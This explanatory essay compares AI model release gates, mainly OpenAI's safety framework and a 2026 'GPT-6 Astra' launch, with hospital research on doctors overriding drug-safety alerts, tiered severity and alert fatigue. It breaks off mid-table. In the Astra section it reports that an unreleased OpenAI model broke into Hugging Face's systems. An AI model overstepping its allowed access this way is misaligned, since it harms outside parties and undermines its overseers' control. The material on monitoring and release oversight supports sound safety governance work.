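# Why automated release gates get overridden, and how to design ones that hold

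## Release gates, alerts and overrides explained

A release gate is a check that software or an AI model must pass before people start using it. Some gates are fully automatic, such as a test program that blocks a new version of an app until every test succeeds. AI companies use a slower kind, in which automated tests measure what a new model can do, and people then read the results and decide whether to launch it. An override happens when someone proceeds despite a closed gate or an on-screen warning.

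Hospitals have worked with warnings of this sort since the 1990s. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of problems such as allergies. Doctors override most of these warnings, and researchers have spent years finding out why. Their work is relevant to AI companies, which now need to build safety checks that people will respect even when they are in a hurry.

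### How an AI company decides on a release

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which test results require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all published one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough that a reader can follow a decision from start to finish.

The process starts with a list of dangers. OpenAI tracks three: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. For each danger, the framework describes two levels of ability, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a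 highly dangerous new one. These levels are thresholds at which different rules start to apply. A High model needs adequate safeguards before launch, and a Critical model needs them during development.

The next step is a set of automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. A model that refuses dangerous questions would score low even if it had the dangerous capability, so the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting tools they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

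The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. A high score alone doesn't decide the finding, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The score therefore works as an alert, and the gate is the human decision that follows it.

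If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists the ways the harm could occur in this launch, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to launch. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

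OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document for Californian and European regulators, describes much the same sequence but adds two points. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, is an example of this sequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold and that the safeguards were now sufficient. It launched Astra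 two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI was already revising its framework by then, but it made the Astra decision under the existing rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to Astra's abilities and to a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

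### How a drug order triggers an alert

Most American hospitals have their alerts because of a federal law. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, traces the history. Developers of the first, homegrown systems could fit them to local patients. In 2009 Congress created incentives for hospitals to adopt electronic records, and a later condition required hospitals to keep checks for drug interactions and drug allergies switched on. Between 2013 and 2014 the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified electronic records rose from 59% to 97%. Most alert software now comes from vendors and is less tailored to the hospital using it, which is one reason to expect alerts that do not fit the patient.

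Suppose a doctor enters an order for amoxicillin, with a dose, for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The software checks the order against rules based on the patient's allergies, other drugs, diagnoses and lab results, and on the drug's usual dose range. The allergy rule matches, and an alert appears before the order goes through. The doctor cancels the order, changes it, or overrides the alert, perhaps after choosing a reason from a list. The system stores the alert and the doctor's response.

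The order corresponds to the model in an AI release, the rules to the tests, and the point at which a rule fires to the indicative threshold. The big difference is the review. In the hospital, one person weighs the warning and decides, often within seconds. At OpenAI, testers send the finding to an advisory group, which passes it to the chief executive, and the process can take weeks.

### The basic terms

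| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | A check that a model or other software must pass before release or internal use | A model stays unreleased until its cyber safeguards pass review |
| Alert | A message from a system that something may be unsafe, whether or not it blocks the user | "Patient allergic to penicillin" |
| Override | Going ahead despite an alert or a failed gate | The doctor orders amoxicillin anyway |
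| Passive alert | An alert that only displays information | A red icon beside the drug's name |
| Interruptive alert | An alert that stops the work until the user responds | A box that covers the order screen |
| Soft stop | An interruptive alert that the user can override alone, sometimes after giving a reason | The doctor types "has tolerated this before" and continues |
| Hard stop | A block that the user cannot pass at all, or only with a third party's approval | The order goes through only if a pharmacist agrees |
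| Tier | A severity level that determines how an alert behaves | The worst drug interactions block the order, the mildest produce a note |
| Alert burden | The number of alerts per unit of work | 11 alerts per 100 drug orders |
| Override rate | The share of alerts shown that users override; the acceptance rate is the share they act on | Doctors override 80 of 100 alerts, a rate of 80% |
| Alert fatigue | A decline in people's response as they receive more alerts, or more irrelevant ones | A doctor reads the first alerts of a shift and clicks the later ones away |
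| Emergency override | A standing right to bypass a control when waiting would cause harm, usually with a log and a later review | A nurse takes a drug from a locked cabinet before the pharmacist has checked the order |
| Safety-eval dashboard | A display of many safety test results for one model, for the people who decide on its release | One page with forty scores in green, yellow and red |

Researchers define "hard stop" and "soft stop" differently. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a hard stop either blocks the user or lets the order through only after a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, it is any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing. A box that requires a typed reason would therefore be a hard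 stop in the North Carolina study, but it is a soft stop in *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review that covers software for questioning unnecessary back scans. The stricter definition is more useful for thinking about authority because it distinguishes having to persuade a pharmacist from typing a reason, which still leaves the decision to the user alone.

"Tier" needs similar care, because a tier has to change what someone must do, and a colored label alone doesn't. OpenAI's framework had "low" and "medium" risk levels until 2025, when the company dropped them, saying they had played no operational part in its work under the framework. It kept High and Critical, each of which changes what the company has to do.

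### How many alerts are right

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the share of all cases that are dangerous; the sensitivity *s*, the share of dangerous cases that set off an alert; and the false alarm rate *f*, the share of safe cases that set off an alert.

Positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

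The top of the fraction counts the correct alerts, and the bottom counts all alerts.

If 1% of 10,000 drug orders are dangerous, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. Software that catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would produce 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones, and miss 10 dangerous orders. That makes 1,080 alerts, an alert burden of about 11 per 100 orders. Only 90 of those alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

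Many people find this surprisingly low for software that catches nine dangerous orders in ten. It is low because there are so many safe orders that false alarms on a tenth of them far outnumber the correct alerts. Catching every dangerous order would raise the share of correct alerts only to about 9%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to nearly half. A higher base rate would have a similar effect. If 10% of orders were dangerous, exactly half of the original software's alerts would be correct.

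The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models, but the inputs are much harder to get. A hospital can ask pharmacists to review a sample of orders and count the dangerous ones. Nobody has a comparable count of models that were truly over a threshold. The base rate also presumably changes as models become more capable, so a test whose alarms were mostly false for one generation of models may produce mostly correct alarms for the next.

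### Why an override is not in itself an error

In the example above, a doctor with perfect judgment would override all 990 false alerts and act on the 90 correct ones, for an override rate of 92%. A careless colleague who dismisses every alert unread has a rate of 100% and lets 90 dangerous orders through. The two rates differ by only eight percentage points, so you can learn very little from an override rate until someone has checked which alerts were correct.

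Some alerts are wrong because of how their designers set them up. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several from hospital practice. One is a reminder for staff admitting a patient to verify the drugs the patient takes at home, but it also fires when an outpatient provider merely opens the record. Another fires if the doctor starts on the drug list before the pharmacist has finished with it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, describes warnings about duplicate or interacting drugs that patients no longer took, triggered by old medication lists. Staff are right to override such alerts, but it is a mistake to leave the rules unchanged.

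An override can also be sound when the alert is accurate. The doctor may know about the interaction, judge the untreated illness to be worse, and order extra blood tests to monitor the patient. The review for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found that whether overrides were appropriate depended largely on the type of alert, which is a reason to be wary of any single figure for a whole hospital.

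Test results at AI companies deserve the same scrutiny. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. This could have justified discounting the alarming score, but OpenAI instead built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and this result supported the alarm raised by the first score.

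An override may be right or wrong, so the default matters when nobody is sure. A soft stop in a hospital lets the doctor carry on at once. OpenAI uses the opposite default for the most serious alerts from the software that monitors its models during training and testing. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

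### Why look to hospitals

Hospital software records large numbers of alerts and responses, and researchers have tested alerts in controlled experiments, some of which tracked patients' health. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, including 13 randomized trials. Prescribing improved in 58 of the 69, and patients did better in seven of the eleven that measured their health. The studies vary in quality. Only two of the randomized trials clearly concealed in advance which group each participant would join, and most of the before-and-after comparisons did not account for the season. Improvements in prescribing were also less common under stricter methods, appearing in 8 of the 13 randomized trials compared with 50 of the other 56 studies. Even so, this evidence is far stronger than the evidence on AI releases,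 which consists of company documents and a handful of well-reported decisions.

The two settings differ mainly in frequency. A doctor sees many alerts in a day, while a company releases a major model a few times a year, so findings about repetition and fatigue may only partly apply to releases. The gap is narrower for the alerts that AI companies generate while training and testing their models. OpenAI's monitoring software checks a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces, and the people on call for those alerts may end up working in conditions more like a doctor's.

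## Drug safety alerts: how often doctors override them, and why

When hospital software warns that two drugs may interact, doctors override the warning about four times out of five. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results of 44 studies and found an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a single hospital can easily fall outside it. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

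For years, papers on drug safety alerts quoted override rates of 49% to 96%. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, and Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) still used it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Staff there overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts.

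O'Sullivan and colleagues also found that the share of overrides reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. So researchers know fairly well how often doctors override these warnings, but much less about how often doing so is a mistake or leads to harm.

### How reviewers judge an override

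Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) describe the usual method for judging whether an override was appropriate, based on 23 studies, in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. A group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses agrees on criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and earlier research. A reviewer then compares the patient's chart with the doctor's reason for the override. For example, if the doctor wrote that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, the reviewer can look for the earlier prescription. Often a second person rates some of the same cases, and the two discuss any disagreement.

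Reviewers within a study tend to agree. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore applied their criteria consistently, but a team with different criteria might have judged the same charts differently.

Verdicts differ a great deal between studies. The table compares two studies from the review by Poly and colleagues, each covering several types of alert. Nanji's team studied outpatients, and Wong's team studied intensive care.

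| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, outpatients | Overrides judged appropriate, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 82% |
| Patient's kidney function | 12% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 14% |

The share of overrides that reviewers approved was similar across studies only for allergy alerts. Doctors often override these because the patient has already taken the drug safely or because the allergy record is wrong, and a reviewer can check both. Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals looking for alerts to revise should start with those for allergies, duplicate drugs and drugs missing from the hospital's preferred list, since reviewers approved of most of those overrides. For drug interactions, the approved share ranged from 0% to 95% across the review, though Poly and colleagues list no criteria for the study that reported 0%.

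Whether an alert was valid is also easy to confuse with whether overriding it was appropriate. In an early study by Weingart and colleagues, an expert panel approved 95.6% of the interaction overrides but considered only 40.6% of the alerts invalid, according to *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007). The panel must therefore have judged many of the alerts valid and still approved the overrides. Poly and colleagues list 63.5% of overrides as appropriate for the same study, with allergy alerts included, but they may have recorded the share of alerts that were valid instead.

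### Bad alerts in Leuven, bad responses in Boston

University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, reserves its strictest drug interaction alert for combinations that its own doctors and pharmacists class as very severe. To continue, a doctor has to type a reason and confirm it with a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 of these alerts over two years. That is fewer than one alert per 100 prescriptions, yet doctors overrode 88.2% of the alerts.

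This looks alarming for a hospital's most serious warning. But pharmacists at Leuven reviewed 14,320 of the overrides, and they recommended a change in only 453 cases, or 3.2%. (O'Sullivan and colleagues give the same figure as the low end of their range for inappropriate overrides, so it presumably comes from this study.)

Half of the alerts warned against combining a newer type of blood thinner with another blood thinner. The software searched for interacting drugs within seven days before and after each new prescription, so a doctor who switched a patient from one blood thinner to the other got a warning about giving both at once. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this warning and found 88 patients' orders in which the two drugs did overlap. The treating doctors had dismissed these correct warnings along with thousands of false ones. They accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88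 cases, which suggests that they had missed the overlap rather than chosen it.

Even so, most of the 173 Leuven doctors who answered a survey found the system at least moderately useful. They disagreed about the blood thinner alert. Of those who named a least useful alert, 36% chose it, and of those who named a most useful one, 31% did. Only about one doctor in ten replied, so these figures may not represent the whole staff.

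By contrast, doctors overrode only 60% of interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston. Their organization had spent years removing false alarms from its list of interactions. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 158 of the 496 overrides, about a third, to be inappropriate. In 45 of these, the drugs could together cause a sharp drop in blood pressure. In 34 they could cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of that brain chemical, and in 26 they could harm the heart.

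So Boston doctors overrode alerts less often, but on these figures their overrides were worse. The comparison is rough because Slight and colleagues sampled the heaviest overriders, and the average Boston doctor probably did better. They also ruled out certain drug combinations before opening any charts, while the Leuven pharmacists looked at each patient and stepped in only when they thought the interaction mattered. The choice of criteria can change the result a lot. Nanji's outpatient study covered the same three years and shared several researchers with the Boston study, but its reviewers approved of only 12% of interaction overrides, compared with 68% in Boston.

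Leuven needed to narrow its 14-day search window. The Boston practices had already removed many false alarms and needed to find out why doctors still dismissed the remaining warnings.

### What the recorded reasons are worth

Alert systems already collect doctors' stated reasons for overrides through menus. At the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. They chose "will monitor" for 33% of the overrides, "would adjust the dose" for 27%, and prior tolerance of the combination for 26%. They selected no reason for 13% and typed their own for less than 1%.

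When a doctor overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor", they usually have to do something later, such as order a blood test, but the alert closes whether or not they do it. Slight and colleagues checked patients' charts to see how often doctors followed up, and set a deadline for each test, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin and three weeks for a clotting test. In the 121 cases where the override was acceptable and the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, doctors ordered the test in time in 43 (36%). They more often kept a promise to adjust the dose, doing so in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

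An override can also be justified when the doctor gives an uninformative reason. The Boston doctors chose "other" without explanation in 80 cases, and Slight and colleagues found a possible justification in the patient's notes in 70 of them. Often the patient had taken both drugs before. In this sample, an unexplained override was more likely to have a possible justification than a promise to monitor the patient was to be followed by a test.

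Requiring doctors to explain an override doesn't ensure that they give a useful explanation. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* covers six US Veterans Affairs medical centers, where doctors had to type a reason to override a critical interaction alert. They left no reason in 53% of cases, probably because the software accepted a space or the Enter key as an answer. Pharmacists rated a reason as useful to a colleague checking the order if it showed that the doctor knew about the interaction and had acted to reduce the danger. Only 20% of the critical overrides came with such a reason.

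Doctors may also not know how the hospital expects them to respond to alerts. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One said nobody had explained how to respond, "so you just choose something that makes sense."

Recorded reasons are more useful as complaints about the alert. In Leuven, the most common reason for overriding the blood thinner warning was "no concurrent therapy", meaning the patient was not on both drugs at once. Anyone who read a few dozen of these could have worked out that the search window was too wide. Reading them all takes time. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarize a year of comments on alerts at Vanderbilt University's medical center, to test whether the summaries could help staff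 improve the alerts.

An AI company would face the same problem if it let staff release a model that failed a safety test as long as they promised to monitor it after launch. Recording that promise is useful only if someone later checks whether they kept it.

### Too much information, or too much repetition

Doctors' stated reasons reveal little, so researchers have looked for patterns in what doctors do. Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but Ancker and colleagues pointed out that people use the term for two different processes.

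One explanation is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort and can't pick out the alerts that matter. If this is right, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, when their patients are more complicated, and when more of the alerts are uninformative. Hospitals could then help by removing useless alerts or reducing the workload.

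The other is desensitization, in which people stop noticing something they have seen many times. If this is the cause, a new alert should work best soon after launch and lose its effect as clinicians get used to it. To counter this, hospitals could retire old alerts or change how they look.

Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas on records from a network of community health centers in and around New York. They followed 112 primary care clinicians, 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can prescribe), from January 2010 to June 2013. In that time, the clinicians saw almost 100,000 patients and received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test. They also received 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Half of the clinicians accepted fewer than 19.4% of their reminders. For drug alerts, the acceptance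 rate was below 1%.

There were too many alerts for experts to judge which ones were informative, so the researchers used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

The table shows the results for reminders. The middle column compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure. The last column gives the change in acceptance after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

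| Measure | Acceptance, above vs. below the median | Adjusted change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits per year | 21.8% vs. 20.6% | No clear change |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% vs. 26.7% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% vs. 25.4% | 10% lower for each 5 percentage points |
| Number of illnesses per patient | 18.9% vs. 23.5% | Lower, but could be chance |
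| Drug alerts per visit | 22.7% vs. 19.8% | 91% higher for each extra alert |

These are relative changes, so they compound. If a clinician accepts 20% of reminders, one more reminder per visit corresponds to an acceptance rate of 14%, and two more to about 10%.

The results only partly fit the overload explanation. Busy clinicians accepted reminders about as often as others did, though they would have accepted fewer if workload were the problem. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which overload doesn't predict either. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many drugs. As predicted, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them and when more were repeats. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, since clinicians accepted so few that the rate could hardly go lower.

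Most of the 30% drop could come from extra reminders that weren't worth acting on, even if clinicians paid as much attention to the rest. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more appeared and the clinician ignored it but treated the others as before, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, because the same number of acceptances would be spread over 4.2 reminders. The study also compares clinicians with one another, so it can't establish that sending the same person fewer reminders would raise that person's acceptance rate.

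The case against repeating alerts is stronger. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. They overrode 99.9% of repeats of drug alerts they had already overridden once, so a hospital could remove nearly all of those repeats without changing what anyone prescribes.

Acceptance also seems to depend on who receives the alert. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were, though both groups accepted very few (0.9% for nurse practitioners and 0.2% for doctors). Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on the advice more because they have less training in pharmacology.

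The test of desensitization was much smaller, because only six new reminders had run long enough and reached enough clinicians. Acceptance of one peaked early and then fell, but it was a flu vaccine reminder for people over 65, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the other three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues concluded that their data did not support desensitization. Six reminders are weak evidence for that conclusion, and an earlier trial had found the opposite. Responses to its alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

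A later study from the University of California, Los Angeles, makes desensitization more plausible. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) tracked a passive alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested depression. It appeared in 55,649 visits to 418 doctors, who at first responded to 50% to 60% of these alerts each month. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months, and the decline began too early for a major software upgrade or the Covid-19 shutdown to have caused it.

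Murad and colleagues also counted how many non-drug alerts each doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. The adjusted chance of a response to the depression alert was 39% for doctors who had seen fewer than 125, 42% for those who had seen 125 to 333, 32% for the next group, and 20% for those who had seen more than 720. Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect, lowering the chance from 35% with none to 30% with three or more. The results held when the researchers adjusted for all stable differences between doctors, so the link isn't just due to some doctors being less responsive than others.

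The two studies are compatible if doctors get used to alerts in general and not to each one separately. Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians responded less to a new reminder over time. Those clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been tired of them before the new ones arrived. Murad and colleagues measured exposure to all alerts together and found that it strongly affected the response to one that was probably relevant most of the time. This suggests that adding a poor alert may weaken the response to another team's good one, and that the damage can take months to appear.

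### The trouble with measuring alert fatigue

Both studies inferred fatigue from clicks rather than measuring it directly, which is normal in the field. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning a rule for deciding whether it is present, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*. Only one review had one, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

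Many claims about alert fatigue are circular. Someone observes a high override rate, calls it alert fatigue, and then gives alert fatigue as the cause. The evidence supports the narrower claim that clinicians tend to respond to a smaller share of alerts when they receive more of them, especially repeats. It doesn't establish how much of this drop comes from exhaustion and how much from a reasonable judgment that the alerts aren't worth reading.

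What a hospital should do depends on whether doctors dismiss alerts automatically or misjudge them. In Nanji's outpatient study, doctors overrode 85% of alerts about the hospital's preferred drug list and 77% of allergy alerts, but only 60% of interaction alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that this variation suggests the doctors were telling the types apart rather than dismissing every alert. Yet reviewers considered most of the interaction overrides wrong, and Ray and colleagues think the doctors may have underestimated how serious the interactions were. Showing fewer alerts would do little to correct that and might hide some real dangers, whereas stating the severity more clearly could help. Hospitals can also make the most severe alerts work differently from the rest.

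The Australian interviews suggest that override logs can also misrepresent how doctors respond to alerts. Some junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they recognized alerts by title or color and dismissed them quickly without feeling tired of them. Others said that an alert could make them think even when they overrode it at once. For some, fatigue meant the effort of reading and interpreting alerts properly. In the log, a doctor tired from that effort might look careful, while one who learned something from an alert and then dismissed it would look careless.

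Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after accounting for other causes. They describe this as a hypothesis that needs testing. The measure would avoid counting sound overrides as fatigue, but people would have to review charts for months or years, and the baseline must predate the fatigue. The clinicians in Ancker's study accepted almost no drug alerts in any year, so their acceptance rate had little room to fall. Nobody can tell from those records whether they had grown tired of the alerts or had never trusted them. An AI company introducing new monitoring alerts can avoid this problem if reviewers judge a sample of the responses from the first week on.

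## Ranking alerts by severity: the Boston hospital studies

If doctors dismiss serious warnings as quickly as trivial ones, a hospital can try making the serious ones harder to dismiss. Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals and clinics in Boston, did this in 2001 when it sorted its drug interaction alerts into three tiers. Its researchers later compared a hospital that used the tiers with one that didn't, and then recorded what happened when a hospital replaced them with commercial software. Doctors accepted far more alerts with the tiers, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the tiers caused, because the hospitals and the software also differed in other ways.

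### How the three tiers work

Partners introduced its first drug interaction alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in 1996. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) reports that every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override it by typing a reason. The 2001 version kept the same list of interactions, but a committee gave each one a severity level that determined how its alert behaved.

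| Tier | What appears | What the doctor must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A red box, with no way to continue the order as it stands | Drop one of the two drugs | Sildenafil (Viagra) with a nitrate, a type of heart drug |
| 2 | A yellow box | Drop one of the drugs or give a reason for keeping both | The antibiotic clarithromycin with the heart drug digoxin |
| 3 | A line of text on the order screen | Nothing | The blood thinner warfarin with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug |

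Tier 1 is a hard stop, and Partners used it sparingly. From February 2004 to February 2005, the software produced 16,603 interaction alerts at 31 primary care practices. Only 73 blocked an order. Another 3,770 interrupted the doctor and asked for a reason, and the remaining 12,760 appeared as lines of text. Under the 1996 design, all 16,603 would have interrupted the doctor.

Doctors at these practices accepted 46% of the tier 2 alerts, meaning they dropped one of the drugs. The rate varied a lot within the tier. They accepted 59 of 65 warnings about two similar migraine drugs, but only 47 of 166 about a steroid combined with a drug for nausea. Paterno suggested using such differences to check whether each interaction was in the right tier. Tier assignments changed over time. In 2004, combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin produced only a line of text, but a decade later the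 combination was in tier 2.

The reasons doctors gave in tier 2 were no more reliable than those in other hospitals' records. One alert warned about combining the painkiller tramadol with a muscle relaxant. Doctors overrode it 27 times with the reason "will adjust dose as recommended", but when Paterno reproduced the alert with a simulated patient, it did not recommend a dose. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) covers ten US sites, whose menus of override reasons had between 3 and 100 options each and 177 different ones in total. Many sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions. If tier 2 worked, it was probably because having to answer made doctors pause, not because of what they wrote.

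### One hospital with tiers, one without

The first real test of the three tiers compared two teaching hospitals in the Partners group that used the same list of interactions. Massachusetts General used the tiers for its inpatients, while Brigham and Women's still interrupted doctors for every interaction. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analyzed 71,350 alerts from the two hospitals over one year.

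Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers, compared with 34% at the hospital without them. For the middle tier, the rates were 29% and 10%. (A 2007 conference slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, gives the second figure as 11%.)

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure how doctors judged the warnings, because the software didn't let them do anything else. Any hospital could reach 100% acceptance for any alert by blocking the order, even if the alert was wrong. Blocking can also harm a patient who urgently needs the drug.

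The 34% is more informative because it shows that, without a block, doctors at Brigham went ahead with about two thirds of the combinations that the committee thought no patient should ever receive. But they accepted these warnings more than three times as often as the middle-severity ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent even when both interrupted them in the same way.

The middle tier is the fairer test of ranking, since doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. Doctors at Massachusetts General accepted nearly three times as many. The researchers thought fewer interruptions had reduced alert fatigue there. That is plausible, but the hospitals also had different staff and ordering systems. The study has no figures from before Massachusetts General adopted tiers, so its doctors may always have been more willing to follow alerts.

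### Brigham switches to commercial software

Brigham's outpatient clinics had their own record system, which did use the three tiers. On May 31, 2015, the hospital replaced it with Epic, a widely used commercial system. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the last six months of the old system with the first six months of the new one.

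The hospital also replaced its list of interactions. Its pharmacists and doctors had spent two decades refining the old list to keep out unimportant alerts. The new one came from First Databank, a commercial supplier, and the hospital used it with few changes. The new software still sorted interactions into three levels, but alerts at every level interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them without giving a reason.

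| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders | About 2 | About 11 |
| Drug alerts of all types per 100 orders | About 9 | About 36 |
| Acceptance of the most severe interaction alerts | 100% | 8.4% |
| Acceptance of middle-tier interaction alerts | 29.3% | 7.5% |

Part of the fall in acceptance from 100% to 8.4% comes from removing the block. A better comparison is with the 34% that Brigham's inpatient doctors accepted in 2004 and 2005, when they could also override the most severe alerts. The comparison is rough because those doctors treated more inpatients and worked from a different list. Still, removing the block does not seem enough to explain a rate as low as 8.4%.

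In the new system, doctors also accepted the most severe alerts barely more often than the middle ones, possibly because the commercial list put less dangerous combinations in its top tier. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) looked at 73 overridden alerts that the new system labeled "contraindicated" (not to be used together) in three of Brigham's intensive care units. Only 12 would have been in tier 1 of the old system.

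Wong and colleagues also checked for harm in the 43 cases where the patient received both drugs, and found none. This is reassuring, but the sample is so small that the true rate of harm could still be about 7%, or higher because some patients had several of the alerts.

### The same drug pairs before and after

The longer list of interactions could explain the lower acceptance rate. Like the extra reminders in Ancker's study, unimportant warnings could have lowered the average without any change in how doctors treated the important ones. If so, the acceptance rate for warnings that appeared in both systems should have stayed the same.

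Wright and colleagues therefore compared individual drug pairs. The table gives four from the middle tier.

| Drug pair | Accepted in the old system | Accepted in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Levofloxacin (another antibiotic) and warfarin | 71 of 265 (26.8%) | 16 of 161 (9.9%) |
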